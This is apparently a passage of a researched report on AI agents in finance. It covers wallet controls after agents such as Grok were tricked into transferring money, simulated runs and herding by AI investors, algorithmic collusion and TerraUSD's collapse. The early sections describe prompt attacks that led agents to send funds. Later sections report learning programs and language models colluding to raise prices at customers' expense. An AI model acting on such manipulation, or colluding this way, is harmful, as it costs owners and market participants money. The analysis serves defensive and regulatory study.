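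It is unclear how much thieves already gain by tricking AI agents into sending money. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector*, an AI-generated summary of press reports, links AI tools to more than $1.1 billion of losses in a year. Thieves rarely disclose their tools, so this figure deserves little weight.

### Which controls would have stopped the May loss?

A spending cap would have blocked the transfer from Grok's wallet. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours, and the transfer was at least 300 times as large. The help page is undated, but since the transfer went through, the limits presumably came later or did not cover that wallet. A $500 cap would also have blocked Lobstar Wilde's transfer, whichever valuation is right, while allowing the $320 gift. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable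 Agent Insurance* (2026), which proposes insurance for losses that agents cause, makes the general point that a check on the amount or the recipient gives the same result no matter how, or whether, someone persuaded the agent.

A list of approved recipients would also have stopped the transfer, as long as the attacker could not add himself to it. Bankr offers such a list, with a waiting period, but it is off by default. According to *Custom policies*, Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, confirms each wallet rule with a one-time code sent by e-mail. An agent that cannot read its owner's e-mail therefore cannot change the list. But a list limits whom an agent can pay, so it would not work for one like Lobstar Wilde, which exists to give money to strangers.

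A list of approved recipients also doesn't establish that the owner wanted to make a particular payment. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed human-written attacks against 14 models in a simulated bank. On a level with one approved recipient, 62.6% of the prompts got all 14 models to request a payment to that recipient. The rules of the test allowed these payments, so they do not count as successful attacks. But a dishonest supplier on the list may be able to persuade an agent to pay the same bill twice.

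It is less clear that a delay would have helped. The attack happened in public, so someone might well have noticed it within a day. But a delayed payment goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. Bankr says nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so Bankr would have had to cancel the payment itself.

Separate approval is safer in that situation, because no money moves if nobody answers. It would have stopped the May transfer if the approval had come through a channel closed to strangers. If Bankrbot had asked Grok on X to confirm, the attacker could have asked Grok to say yes. A second language model is also a poor substitute for a person or a fixed rule. *Proof-Gated Signing* reports a scripted test of the fake-bridge deposit in which both language-model judges allowed it and a plain list of approved addresses refused it. Patlan and colleagues regard manual confirmation as a last resort, since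 it defeats the purpose of automation. A sensible compromise is to ask only about exceptions, as in the stricter mode of the MetaMask wallet, where anything outside the owner's rules needs a second form of approval (MetaMask's *Trading modes*).

Narrower permissions would have prevented the transfer. Bankr now lets owners turn off payments ordered through replies on X, and with that setting Bankrbot would have ignored Grok's message. Revoking the wallet's permissions after the transfer would have been useless, and so would Bankr's button for pausing all transactions. Only the owner should be able to widen a wallet's permissions, but in May, if the reports are right, a stranger widened them by sending the wallet a membership token.

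*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) proves, for a model of agent payments, that a signed permission keeps payments within the owner's wishes only if it restricts the recipient, the total amount and the time of payment. If an owner allows $500 per payment but sets no total, a thief can collect $500 again and again.

These controls do much less against false news. An agent that sells its shares because of a false report of an arrest is trading on an approved exchange, possibly within its cap, and sends no money to a stranger's address. A limit on order size makes each mistake smaller, but the agent can repeat the mistake for as long as it treats the report as true.

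## Experiments on runs and herding among AI investors

A false report that tricks one trading agent into selling costs the agent's owner money, but if thousands of agents read it and all sell, the price can collapse for everyone. There is little evidence from real markets on whether agents would all sell, because firms still rarely let AI trade on its own. Economists have therefore put AI agents into simplified games where they can count how many leave and how many stay.

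### A fund that punishes the last to leave

The simulated mutual fund mentioned in the first section comes from a European Central Bank working paper. In it, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, give 50 investors one share each. Twenty of them never sell. The other 30 must each decide whether to redeem, which means handing the share back for 1 today, or to stay until the fund's investments mature. To pay those who leave, the fund has to sell investments cheaply, so paying out 1 uses up 1.25 of its assets. The investors who stay share the rest:

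payoff for staying = 2 × θ × (50 − 1.25 × W) ÷ (50 − W)

W is the number of investors who redeem, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the investments do.

When θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody leaves, compared with 1 from redeeming. Staying pays 1.125 if 10 investors leave and 1 if 20 leave. An investor who stays while the other 29 leave gets 0.79. Each exit makes the next one more attractive, as in the run on Aave in April, although this fund always has enough to pay everyone who redeems.

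Below θ = 0.5, an investor should leave even if everyone else stays. Above roughly 0.77, she should stay even if the other 29 leave. Between those values, her best choice is to do whatever the others do, so expectations of a run and expectations of calm are both self-fulfilling. This range widens as selling assets costs more. If paying out 1 used up only 1.05 of assets, the range would end at about 0.54. If it used up 1.35, the range would end at 0.97.

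### The hot stove effect

Anand and colleagues had 30 Q-learning programs play this game for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. Each program kept its own scores for redeeming and staying, and learned only from its own payoffs. By the end, all 30 redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was higher. An investor who expected each of the others to redeem with probability one half would switch at the same point.

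The researchers then added the risk of default without changing the average payoff. The investments now paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. At θ = 0.9, staying still pays 1.8 on average if nobody leaves, so an investor who cares only about the average payoff should behave as before. The Q-learning programs instead kept redeeming together until θ reached roughly 0.85, well into the range where staying is better whatever the others do.

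A made-up example shows why. Suppose a program has learned the correct value of staying at θ = 0.9, so its score for staying is 1.8 and its score for redeeming is 1. Then the fund defaults once. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new score for staying is

1.8 + 0.5 × (0 − 1.8) = 0.9

Redeeming now has the higher score, so the program redeems. It gets 1 every time and never learns what staying would have paid, so nothing corrects the 0.9. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

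The experiment itself used a learning rate of 0.1, so a single default lowered a score much less. At θ = 0.8, a score of 1.6 falls below 1 after five defaults in a row. The chance that any given five rounds all end in default is about 1 in 3,000, so such streaks are likely over half a million rounds. The programs also tried actions at random, which could have corrected a low score, but they did so less often over time, and in under 1% of rounds by the end. In a separate test at θ = 0.8, programs with different learning rates all learned to stay at first. The fast learners later drifted back to redeeming, while the slowest were still staying when the simulation ended.

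When investors got back 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, with the same average payoff, the programs redeemed in fewer cases, and the point at which they switched to staying fell by about 20 percentage points. When all the investors could leave and the fund could run out of cash, the programs kept redeeming up to about θ = 0.95, even though redeeming had become risky too.

Continued experimenting would also correct the scores, but Anand and colleagues consider this unrealistic because training is expensive. That argument is good for a live market but weaker for a simulator, where a bad trade uses only computing time. A program could also average all its past payoffs equally, so that one more default would barely change the average, though it would then be slow to notice a real change in the market. The result is a serious warning about one simple training method, but a careful trading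 firm might avoid the problem.

In a summary of the work, Anand and colleagues contrast this outcome with collusion, in which learning programs settle on behaviour that profits all of them. Here the programs also ended up acting together, but each earned less than it could have.

### Language models in the same fund

The researchers simulated the language-model investors by sending 30 separate requests to DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Every request contained the payoff formula and the same numbers, and the model's randomness setting was zero. All 30 copies redeemed when θ was below 0.5 and stayed when it was above 0.77. Default risk made almost no difference, because the model calculated the average payoff and had no series of chance losses to learn from.

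Between those values, the copies split. Their arithmetic was correct. At θ = 0.6, for example, they calculated that the tipping point was 20 exits. But the prompt gave them no basis for predicting what the others would do. Some copies reasoned that everyone would see the advantage of staying, and stayed. Others either assumed that the rest would choose at random or prepared for the worst, and they redeemed. Tiny numerical differences between runs of the same model apparently led the copies to reason differently. Anand and colleagues used another language model to sort these explanations, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

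Giving each copy different information made their reasoning more alike. When each received its own estimate of θ, wrong by up to 0.05, all 30 reasoned that the others would redeem below some cut-off. At θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, depending on their estimates. Economic theory predicts this kind of behaviour, but the theory was probably in the model's training data, since the model sometimes named the textbook problem, a global game, in its reasoning. The prompt also stated how large the errors could be, which no real investor knows. The researchers expect more disagreement without that information. Q-learning programs with equally noisy estimates redeemed more often than the theory predicts, although they no longer all redeemed together.

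The wording of the prompt mattered too. Fewer copies chose the option equivalent to redeeming when the prompt described an abstract choice between A and B, with no mention of a fund. The researchers suspect mentioning money triggers caution the model learned in training, but they did not test this.

### Copying the crowd

Investors in the fund leave because other people's exits reduce their own payoff. Investors may also copy others because they think the others know something. Economists call it herding when an investor ignores her own information and follows the majority. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested language models for herding by repeating an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

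In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders act one after another, and each can buy one unit, sell one or do nothing. Each trader sees all earlier trades and receives a private hint about the asset's value, which is right 70% of the time. In one version, the price adjusts fully to every trade, so copying others is never profitable. In the other, the price adjusts slowly because the pricing formula treats most trades as random, so copying is sometimes profitable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro took the place of the professionals.

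The table gives the share of each kind of decision, with the AI agents' shares averaged over the four models. The professionals' herding rates come from the updated version, Hansen and Lee's *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026). Most of the remaining decisions were to follow the hint in only one direction or not to trade.

| Traders | Followed their own hint | Herded | Traded against the crowd |
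|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, price adjusts fully | 45.7% | 4.9% | 8.9% |
| AI agents, price adjusts fully | 61.0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Professionals, price adjusts slowly | 50.9% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| AI agents, price adjusts slowly | 97.4% | 0% | 0% |
| AI agents told when copying pays, price adjusts slowly | 18.7% | 47.4% | 6.6% |

Without special advice the AI agents never herded, but the professionals seldom did either, so the gap is only five or six percentage points. The agents' reason for not herding was also poor, since they ignored the earlier trades. In one case, four of the six earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one, so it would have sold on a bad hint. A trader who took the earlier trades into account would have valued the asset at 96 after a good hint and 83 after a bad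 one, and bought either way.

Hansen and Lee describe the agents in the last row as guided to maximise profit, but whenever copying paid, the agents' prompt explicitly stated that the best choice was to follow the herd, whatever their hint. With this advice they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. The share of decisions in which copying paid also rose, from 37% to 82%, probably because each copied trade lengthened the run of purchases or sales that the next agent saw, which made copying more likely to pay again.

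In another test, the researchers told the models to act as professional traders trained to maximise profits for their firm. This hardly changed the results, so the increase in herding came from the advice about when to copy, not from the goal of making money. A trading firm could not give such advice, because nobody in a real market knows in advance when the crowd is right.

### Why AI might make crises more abrupt

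*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a mathematical model in which a shock hits the financial system and every investor either runs or stays. A crisis follows if the share of investors who run exceeds the system's resilience. An investor who runs neither gains nor loses money. Staying always costs c, and brings in b only if there is no crisis. When investors have only private estimates of the system's resilience, a crisis occurs whenever that resilience is below c ÷ b.

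Suppose staying costs 1 and brings in 2, so the tipping point is a resilience of 0.5, and investors run if their estimate of resilience is lower than that. If the estimates can be wrong by up to 0.05, 30% of investors run at a resilience of 0.52 and 70% at 0.48. If the errors are at most 0.01, nobody runs at 0.52 and everybody runs at 0.48. If AI investors read the data more accurately than people do, the tipping point would stay the same. Their accuracy would prevent some needless selling, but it would also remove the partial withdrawals that the authorities might have taken as a warning.

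Speed does move the tipping point. In the model, people who try to run succeed only with probability p, while AI always gets out:

tipping point = (c ÷ b) × [(1 − m) × p + m]

Here m is the share of investors that are AI. If c ÷ b is 0.5 and p is 0.6, the tipping point is 0.3 with no AI, 0.4 if half the investors are AI and 0.5 if all of them are. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive the shock if all its investors were people, but not if half of them were AI.

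The assumption that AI investors always withdraw in time is doubtful when most investors are AI, because even if all of them are fast, some must still be last. On Aave in April, almost all the lendable ether was gone within two hours, and even a fast program that arrived later could not have withdrawn much. The formula is more convincing for a market where a few fast programs trade among slower people.

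Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI systems to rely on the same public data, which would make it easier for investors to move together without agreeing to. They add that AI earns trust by performing well in calm times, while every crisis differs from those in the training data. Firms may therefore rely on AI most when it is least reliable. They expect AI to smooth out small daily movements but make rare crises faster and worse. The model shows that this is possible, but not how likely it is, because it assumes that AI is faster and better informed.

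### Do shared models lead to shared behaviour?

If many firms use similar models and buy data from the same few vendors, they may see the same risks and sell at the same time. Danielsson and Uthemann call this a risk monoculture. The experiments partly support this worry but also show that the number of firms sharing a model is a poor measure of the danger.

The 30 copies of DeepSeek's model had the same instructions and information. They all agreed when the payoffs gave a clear answer, but split when staying and leaving could both be right. Copies of one model seem to behave uniformly when the evidence is clear, and much less uniformly when the decision depends on guessing what others will do. This casts some doubt on the idea that common information makes AI agents move together, although the result comes from a single model making a single decision.

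The Q-learning programs, on the other hand, produced runs without sharing a model. Each learned separately, but all used the same method on the same kind of payoffs. A supervisor who checked only which firms had bought the same model would miss such a run. Anand and colleagues therefore want regulators to collect data on which types of AI firms use and how they train them.

The low herding rates in Hansen and Lee's experiment don't rule out AI traders all buying or all selling at once. Each trader's hint was drawn separately, so agents that followed their own hints often traded in opposite directions. Agents that all read the same news feed would in effect receive the same hint, and if they followed it, they would all trade in the same direction. The study's definition would not count this as herding. Hansen and Lee leave the effects of shared models to other researchers.

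One of their side experiments is better evidence for the worry. They had originally used white for good hints and blue for bad ones. When they switched to red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought on bad hints and sold on good ones, even though the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved as before. If every trader in a market had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of them would have made the wrong trades, whereas only some would have in a market with a mixture of models. Shared mistakes are therefore a better-supported reason than shared judgement for wanting a variety of models.

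Using a variety of models also has limits, because the same instructions can make different models behave alike. When the price adjusted slowly and the prompt explained when copying was profitable, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, which come from different companies, each herded in 75% of decisions. Nova Pro got the same advice but never herded.

### What a game with two choices leaves out

An investor in the simulated fund can only redeem or stay. A real investor could also sell a tenth of her holding, insure against a loss or wait a day for more news, and these options might turn a sudden run into a slower decline. Other simplifications understate the risk. The simulated fund always sells at the same discount, however many investors leave. In a real crisis the discount usually grows as more people sell, and the losses can then spread to other funds that hold the same investments.

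The language models were also given the payoff formula and the number of investors who could leave, which real investors have to guess. The Q-learning programs' training was equally unrealistic, because it included a great many defaults over half a million rounds. A program trained on ten calm years of real prices might never have encountered a default, and could make the opposite mistake by staying far too long.

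Each simulated fund contained only one type of AI and no people. If half the investors were Q-learning programs, their early exits might lead the language models to leave too, or the language models that stayed might keep the losses small enough for the fund to recover. Anand and colleagues name mixed populations as a subject for further research. Hansen and Lee likewise stress that they did not try to model a realistic market.

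All the language models in these experiments date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The colour test shows how much can change between versions of a model, so newer models need their own tests. The mechanisms, such as a default that permanently lowers a score, are more likely to carry over to real markets than the exact numbers. The figure of 0.85 is no basis for predicting when investors would flee a real fund.

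### Project Logos

In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building a more realistic simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents will act as portfolio managers, deciding over time how to divide money among investments. The researchers will compare them, under the same conditions, with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for what makes their decisions more or less alike.

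BIS's *Project Logos*, the project's poster, adds that the researchers will examine whether stress and uncertainty amplify the effects, and will explore interventions that might change the agents' behaviour. This work could help answer Breeden's question about whether markets need guardrails against faulty AI. It would also let the central banks test a safeguard, such as a trading halt, on agents that can respond to it, which neither the fund game nor the herding experiment allows.

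BIS plans to produce a proof of concept and a report. The project's page, last updated on 4 June 2026, lists the work as ongoing and gives no findings. It describes managers that use language models or fixed rules but doesn't mention reinforcement learning, which produced the worst runs in *Ex Machina*.

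## Trading algorithms that learn to collude

Unlike the Q-learning investors in *Ex Machina*, Q-learning programs in some other simulated markets have profited from acting together, at the expense of the people they trade with. Economists call this algorithmic collusion, and studied it first among programs that set shop prices and later among programs that trade securities.

### Two sellers that never communicate

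In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) use two Q-learning programs to set prices for two competing firms. In each round, each program picks one of 15 prices for its firm. The programs can't exchange messages, and they start with no information about demand. Each receives only its own profit and the two prices from the previous round.

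A price cut today may change the rival's price tomorrow, so the programs' scores also count future profit:

new score = old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation − old score)

Here δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. There are 225 such pairs, so each program has 3,375 scores to learn.

Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome by comparing extra profits:

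collusion measure = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what a firm earns when neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its price. Monopoly profit is what it earns if one owner sets both prices. The measure is how far the programs' profit rises above the competitive level, as a share of the gap between the two. If competitive profit is 100 a day, monopoly profit is 150 and the programs earn 140 each, the measure is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. In the experiment, it averaged between 0.7 and 0.9 for every combination of learning speed and exploration that the researchers tried.

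To rule out bad learning as the cause of the high prices, the researchers waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price in the next round, and so did the first once it was free to choose again. Prices usually climbed back within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, because the price war cost more than the extra sales brought in. Economists call this response punishment, although here it only means that low prices had earned the best scores after a price cut.

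The programs also priced more competitively when punishment could not work. When δ was 0.35, future losses hardly counted and the measure fell to 0.16. It was also low when the programs had no memory of earlier prices.

### A market with two informed traders

A shop's price is public, but a trader usually can't see how much a rival has bought. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether collusion can survive without that information. In each round of their simulation, traders buy or sell an asset that expires at the end of the round, like a futures contract on its last day. Two speculators, both Q-learning programs, receive the asset's true value in advance. Noise traders buy and sell at random. A third group ignores news and buys whenever the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sets the price after seeing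 the total orders from speculators and noise traders, but can't tell the two groups' orders apart.

Suppose the asset is normally worth 100, but its true value this time is 112. Each unit the speculators buy raises the price by 1, and the random orders cancel out. The paper's formulas then give the first and last rows of this table.

| Each speculator buys | Price | Profit of each | Collusion measure |
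|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units (competition) | 108 | 16 | 0 |
| 3.5 units | 107 | 17.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 units (a cartel, acting as one trader) | 106 | 18 | 1 |

In this example, the two speculators collude by limiting how much they buy. If both buy 3 units, either could increase its profit by buying more. If one buys 4.5 while the other still buys 3, the first earns 20.25 and the other's profit drops to 13.5.

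In the simulated market with little random trading, the measure averaged about 0.75, and the programs earned about 10% more than under competition. The gain was modest despite the high measure because even a perfect cartel would earn only 12.5% more than competitors in this example (middle row).

Other investors lose in a less visible way. The price is 4 below the true value under competition and 5 below in the middle row, so anyone who relies on the price learns less about what the asset is worth. Dou and colleagues find that more collusion leads to larger pricing errors and less informative prices. Liquidity also falls, meaning the market maker has to absorb more of each extra random order.

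### Punishment through the price

The speculators can use the price to detect each other's orders. If the asset was worth 112 and the price reached only 107, both probably limited their orders, whereas at 109 at least one probably traded more aggressively. Each program's situation includes the last price and the last true value, so its scores can depend on the difference between them.

The programs learn to collude without being instructed to. Early in training, each program faces a rival that trades at random, and large orders do well against it. Both programs therefore start placing large orders, which drives their profit down to the competitive level. Occasionally, a random trial shows that small orders earn more after a round in which the price moved only moderately. Once both programs place small orders after moderate price moves, the price keeps moving moderately, so they continue to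 place small orders. After a big price move, large orders still have the best score, so both programs return to them, and this acts as the punishment for breaking the pattern.

The researchers tested this by adding an unexpected random order to the market. When it was about 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the programs did not react. When it was 2.5% or more, both traded aggressively in the next round, and they reacted about as strongly to 2.5% as to 15%. Two rounds later, they had mostly returned to normal. The programs reacted even though no speculator had cheated, because they could not tell a rival's order from a random one. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, the collusion disappeared.

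This route works only if each speculator can infer the other's trades from the price, so it fails when there is a lot of random trading. It also fails when few investors ignore the news, because the market maker then concentrates on guessing the true value from the orders. Speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid giving their information away, and their orders move the price too little for either to monitor the other.

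### A shared learning bias

Collusion did not end when the price became too noisy for punishment. The programs still held back, for a different reason.

In the example above, if the other speculator buys 4 units, buying 4 is better than buying 3, because it earns 16 on average instead of 15. If random orders then push the price up or down by 10, buying 4 earns either −24 or 56, while buying 3 earns either −15 or 45. After a few unlucky rounds, the program may stop buying 4 for good, as in the hot stove effect. A lucky run has no lasting effect, because the program keeps buying 4 until ordinary results bring the score for that order back down.

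Anand and colleagues note that Dou and colleagues' experiment resembles their own, but in Dou and colleagues' market, two programs that both trade cautiously each earn more than competing programs would. Dou and colleagues call this route to collusion "artificial stupidity" and the route that relies on punishment "artificial intelligence".

| | Little random trading | Much random trading |
|---|---|---|
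| Many investors who ignore news | Punishment | Learning bias |
| Few investors who ignore news | Learning bias | Learning bias |

When many investors ignore news, the collusion measure is high at both ends of the top row and lower in between. This makes collusion hard to fix, because making prices harder to read would disrupt punishment but could strengthen the learning bias. More informed speculators reduce collusion whether it comes from punishment or from the learning bias.

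Market makers could collude as well. They earn the gap between their buying and selling prices, so collusion would widen that gap. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) study Q-learning market makers, and Anand and colleagues count this study among the evidence of collusion by algorithms. According to Dou and colleagues, these market makers have no memory of past prices. They therefore cannot punish each other, and any excess profit must come from how they learn.

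### Language models set high prices without training

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer used language models as the sellers in the same market that Calvano and colleagues had studied. They asked each model in everyday language to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or that the competitor was also a program. Prices soon rose well above the competitive level.

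Prices and profits depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The firms' profits came close to those of a monopoly when the prompt repeated that long-run profit was the goal. Another version mentioned that a lower price could sell more units, and it led to lower prices, though they were still above the competitive level. A regulator searching for suspicious words would find none in either prompt.

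Warnings about price wars also appeared more often in the models' written reasoning under the first prompt. To find out whether these warnings affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced a model's latest reasoning with text from another session containing advice against a price war. The model then set much higher prices. This experiment is better evidence that the reasoning affected prices than a model's explanation alone. The main results also held for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

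In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between themselves. Like the pricing experiments, this experiment concerns sellers of goods, so it doesn't show that language models would restrain their trading in a securities market, where a rival's order is hidden among many others.

### How well the results carry over to real markets

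Training takes a very long time. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment needed about 850,000 rounds on average at mid-range settings. For a shop that changed its prices every five minutes, that would take eight years, although profits began to rise well before the end. Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At a thousand rounds a second, which is far faster than real contracts expire, the longest runs would last 19 months.

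Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them. But what a program learns with one partner may not work with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the collusion measure fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then rose to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Training in advance therefore shortens the time programs need to learn to collude with new partners, but they still have to learn. The learning bias may transfer more easily, since it requires no coordination with a particular partner.

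Language models come already trained, so the need for long training is no obstacle to using them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that they can work in many markets from written instructions, which makes them plausible candidates for setting real prices. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

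Most of the experiments also have very few competitors. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the measure fell from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. When a firm entered and left at random, the measure was below 0.6 and punishments were mild. The relevant number in a securities market is how many traders hold the same information about the same asset, which may be small even in a busy market with far more than four traders.

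A third objection is that the researchers choose how the programs explore. Both groups reduce random trials to almost none, whereas a firm in a changing market might keep experimenting and disrupt any pattern. The results hold across a wide range of learning speeds and exploration rates, which answers the charge that the researchers picked convenient settings but doesn't show what a different kind of algorithm would do. Collusion that comes from the learning bias looks more fragile here than collusion sustained by punishment. A program that holds back because its scores are wrong gives up profit that a competitor with a better method could take. Punishment is harder to exploit because it makes undercutting unprofitable.

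There is field evidence of collusion among shops, but it is indirect. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Margins rose at stations with local competitors, but in markets with two stations they rose only if both seemed to have adopted the software. This pattern is consistent with collusion. However, the researchers could not inspect the software, and they inferred adoption from changes in how often and how finely stations adjusted their prices. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Adams and co-authors, in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but so could software that is better at finding what customers will pay.

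The evidence that trading algorithms learn to collude in securities markets still comes from simulations. Reinforcement learning is already used in these markets, and Dou and colleagues mention a Nasdaq order type based on it that the SEC has approved. It is not known whether such programs collude by trading less aggressively, but the simulations are a good reason to check.

### Collusion without an agreement

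Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, applies only if competitors have made an agreement, so investigators look for messages, meetings or other signs of a shared plan. The programs in these experiments produce no such evidence. Customers of two firms could pay cartel prices even if each firm simply bought a trading program, told it to make money and never contacted the other.

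Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that programs with neither an agreement nor an intention cannot collude, because to collude is to agree in secret. He is right about the ordinary meaning, which also matters to courts. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they earn more than they would by competing, while each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense. Calvano and colleagues also require a scheme of rewards and punishments, which would exclude the learning bias. Other investors lose the same amount under any of these definitions, so the choice of definition doesn't settle whether regulators should act.

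Rules against market manipulation don't fit much better. They typically target people who mislead others or push a price to an artificial level, and in the United States prosecutors usually have to prove intent. A speculator who buys 3.5 units instead of 4 has placed a genuine order and hasn't lied to anyone. Even a rule that ignored intent would have to make it an offence to trade too little, and traders have many innocent reasons for doing so, such as a lack of capital.

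Firms may still be responsible for the software they install. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was warning firms that don't understand their own software, but his statement doesn't make parallel high prices illegal. Legal caution can also make pricing algorithms harder to scrutinise. One law firm advises clients to disclose nothing publicly about theirs, because regulators might treat the disclosure as a signal to competitors.

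### What a monitor could measure

The collusion measure is hard to use outside a simulation because it requires knowing what profits would be under competition and under monopoly. In the trading example, a supervisor would have to know that the asset was worth 112. When a contract expires soon after it is traded, its true value becomes known, so the supervisor could at least calculate the pricing error. If prices were persistently wrong in the direction that restrained trading by speculators would cause, that would be a reason to look closer.

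Supervisors can also look for patterns in prices and orders. If algorithms collude through punishment, several firms would trade aggressively after an unusual price move and then ease off together. Price patterns exposed suspicious conduct among human dealers in 1994, when the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many large Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. But firms may also react alike to the same news.

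*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes that regulators run their own software agents, which would collect anonymised data from many firms and watch for collusive patterns. The agents would need data from several firms because one firm's orders can look reasonable on their own. The proposal is only a design, and its case study covers fake orders rather than collusion.

The most informative test would use the programs themselves. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing algorithm and run it in a copy of its market, which they could never do with a human manager. In the trading example, a tester could take two programs that each buy 3.5 units and force one to buy 4.25, raising its earnings in that round from 17.5 to about 18.06. If the other program then placed larger orders for a round or two before reducing them, the tester would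 have found punishment. If it didn't react, and the forced program kept earning more, the likely explanation would be a learning bias.

The tester would need both firms' trained programs, because coordination depends on the particular pair. In a market with much random trading, the test would also need many repetitions to detect a 3% difference. With language models, the tester would need each firm's exact prompt and would have to repeat the test whenever either firm changed its prompt, since one extra sentence about selling more units was enough to lower prices.

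## Algorithms in charge of money and economic policy

The programs in the collusion experiments only took part in markets, but researchers have also let learning programs set interest rates and taxes, which affect everyone in an economy. So far they have done this only in simulations. TerraUSD, a stablecoin that collapsed in May 2022, is the clearest real case of a currency whose stability depended on an algorithm, though that algorithm was a fixed exchange rule and involved no AI.

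### How TerraUSD held its price

TerraUSD ran on Terra, a blockchain developed by Terraform Labs. The other major stablecoins were backed by assets such as government bonds, but TerraUSD relied only on a program that let anyone exchange one TerraUSD for one dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, Terra's own currency. People could also exchange LUNA for TerraUSD at the same rate, and the program destroyed whichever currency it took in.

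In calm times, this rule let traders profit by keeping the price near a dollar. If TerraUSD fell to $0.98, a trader could buy one, exchange it for $1 of LUNA and sell the LUNA for a two-cent profit. Such purchases pushed the price back up, and each exchange took one TerraUSD out of circulation. If the price rose to $1.02, the trader could exchange $1 of LUNA for one TerraUSD and sell it at a profit.

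A trader who redeemed TerraUSD received new LUNA, which gave the trader a share of LUNA's total value at the expense of existing holders. *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023) compares TerraUSD to convertible debt, a loan that the lender can swap for shares in the borrower. If investors had always treated TerraUSD as a claim on LUNA, LUNA's price would already have reflected the new coins, and redemptions need not have lowered it. But TerraUSD could be redeemed in full only if all LUNA together was worth at least as much. If people held 18.5 billion TerraUSD and all LUNA was worth $15 billion, no amount of new LUNA could provide a dollar for every TerraUSD.

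The supply of TerraUSD reached 18.5 billion, mainly because Anchor, a lending protocol on Terra, paid depositors 19.5% a year. Similar deposits on Aave earned 2–3%. Anchor's income did not cover the interest, and by April 2022 the subsidy that made up the difference had reached $6 million a day. Anchor held around 12 billion TerraUSD just before the crash.

### The spiral in May 2022

The number of LUNA that the program had to create depended on LUNA's price:

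LUNA created per TerraUSD = 1 ÷ price of LUNA in dollars

| Price of LUNA | LUNA created for one TerraUSD | LUNA created for a million TerraUSD |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 0.0125 | 12,500 |
| $1 | 1 | 1 million |
| $0.01 | 100 | 100 million |
| $0.000001 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On 7 May two large accounts withdrew almost 400 million TerraUSD from Anchor. Anyone could see this on the blockchain, and other large holders followed. Terraform and a foundation linked to it spent about $2.5 billion buying TerraUSD and LUNA to support the price. LUNA had been losing value since early April, and on the evening of 9 May its market capitalisation fell to that of TerraUSD. TerraUSD dropped to $0.75.

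From then on, redemptions made the problem worse. People who redeemed TerraUSD sold the new LUNA they received, which lowered its price, so the next redemption created more of it. Between 7 and 13 May, users redeemed 7.42 billion TerraUSD. At $80 per LUNA, those redemptions would have created about 93 million LUNA. Liu and colleagues found that the supply instead grew from less than 1 billion to 5.89 trillion, almost 800 new LUNA for every TerraUSD redeemed. By the end of 13 May, a LUNA was worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent and TerraUSD was below $0.20.

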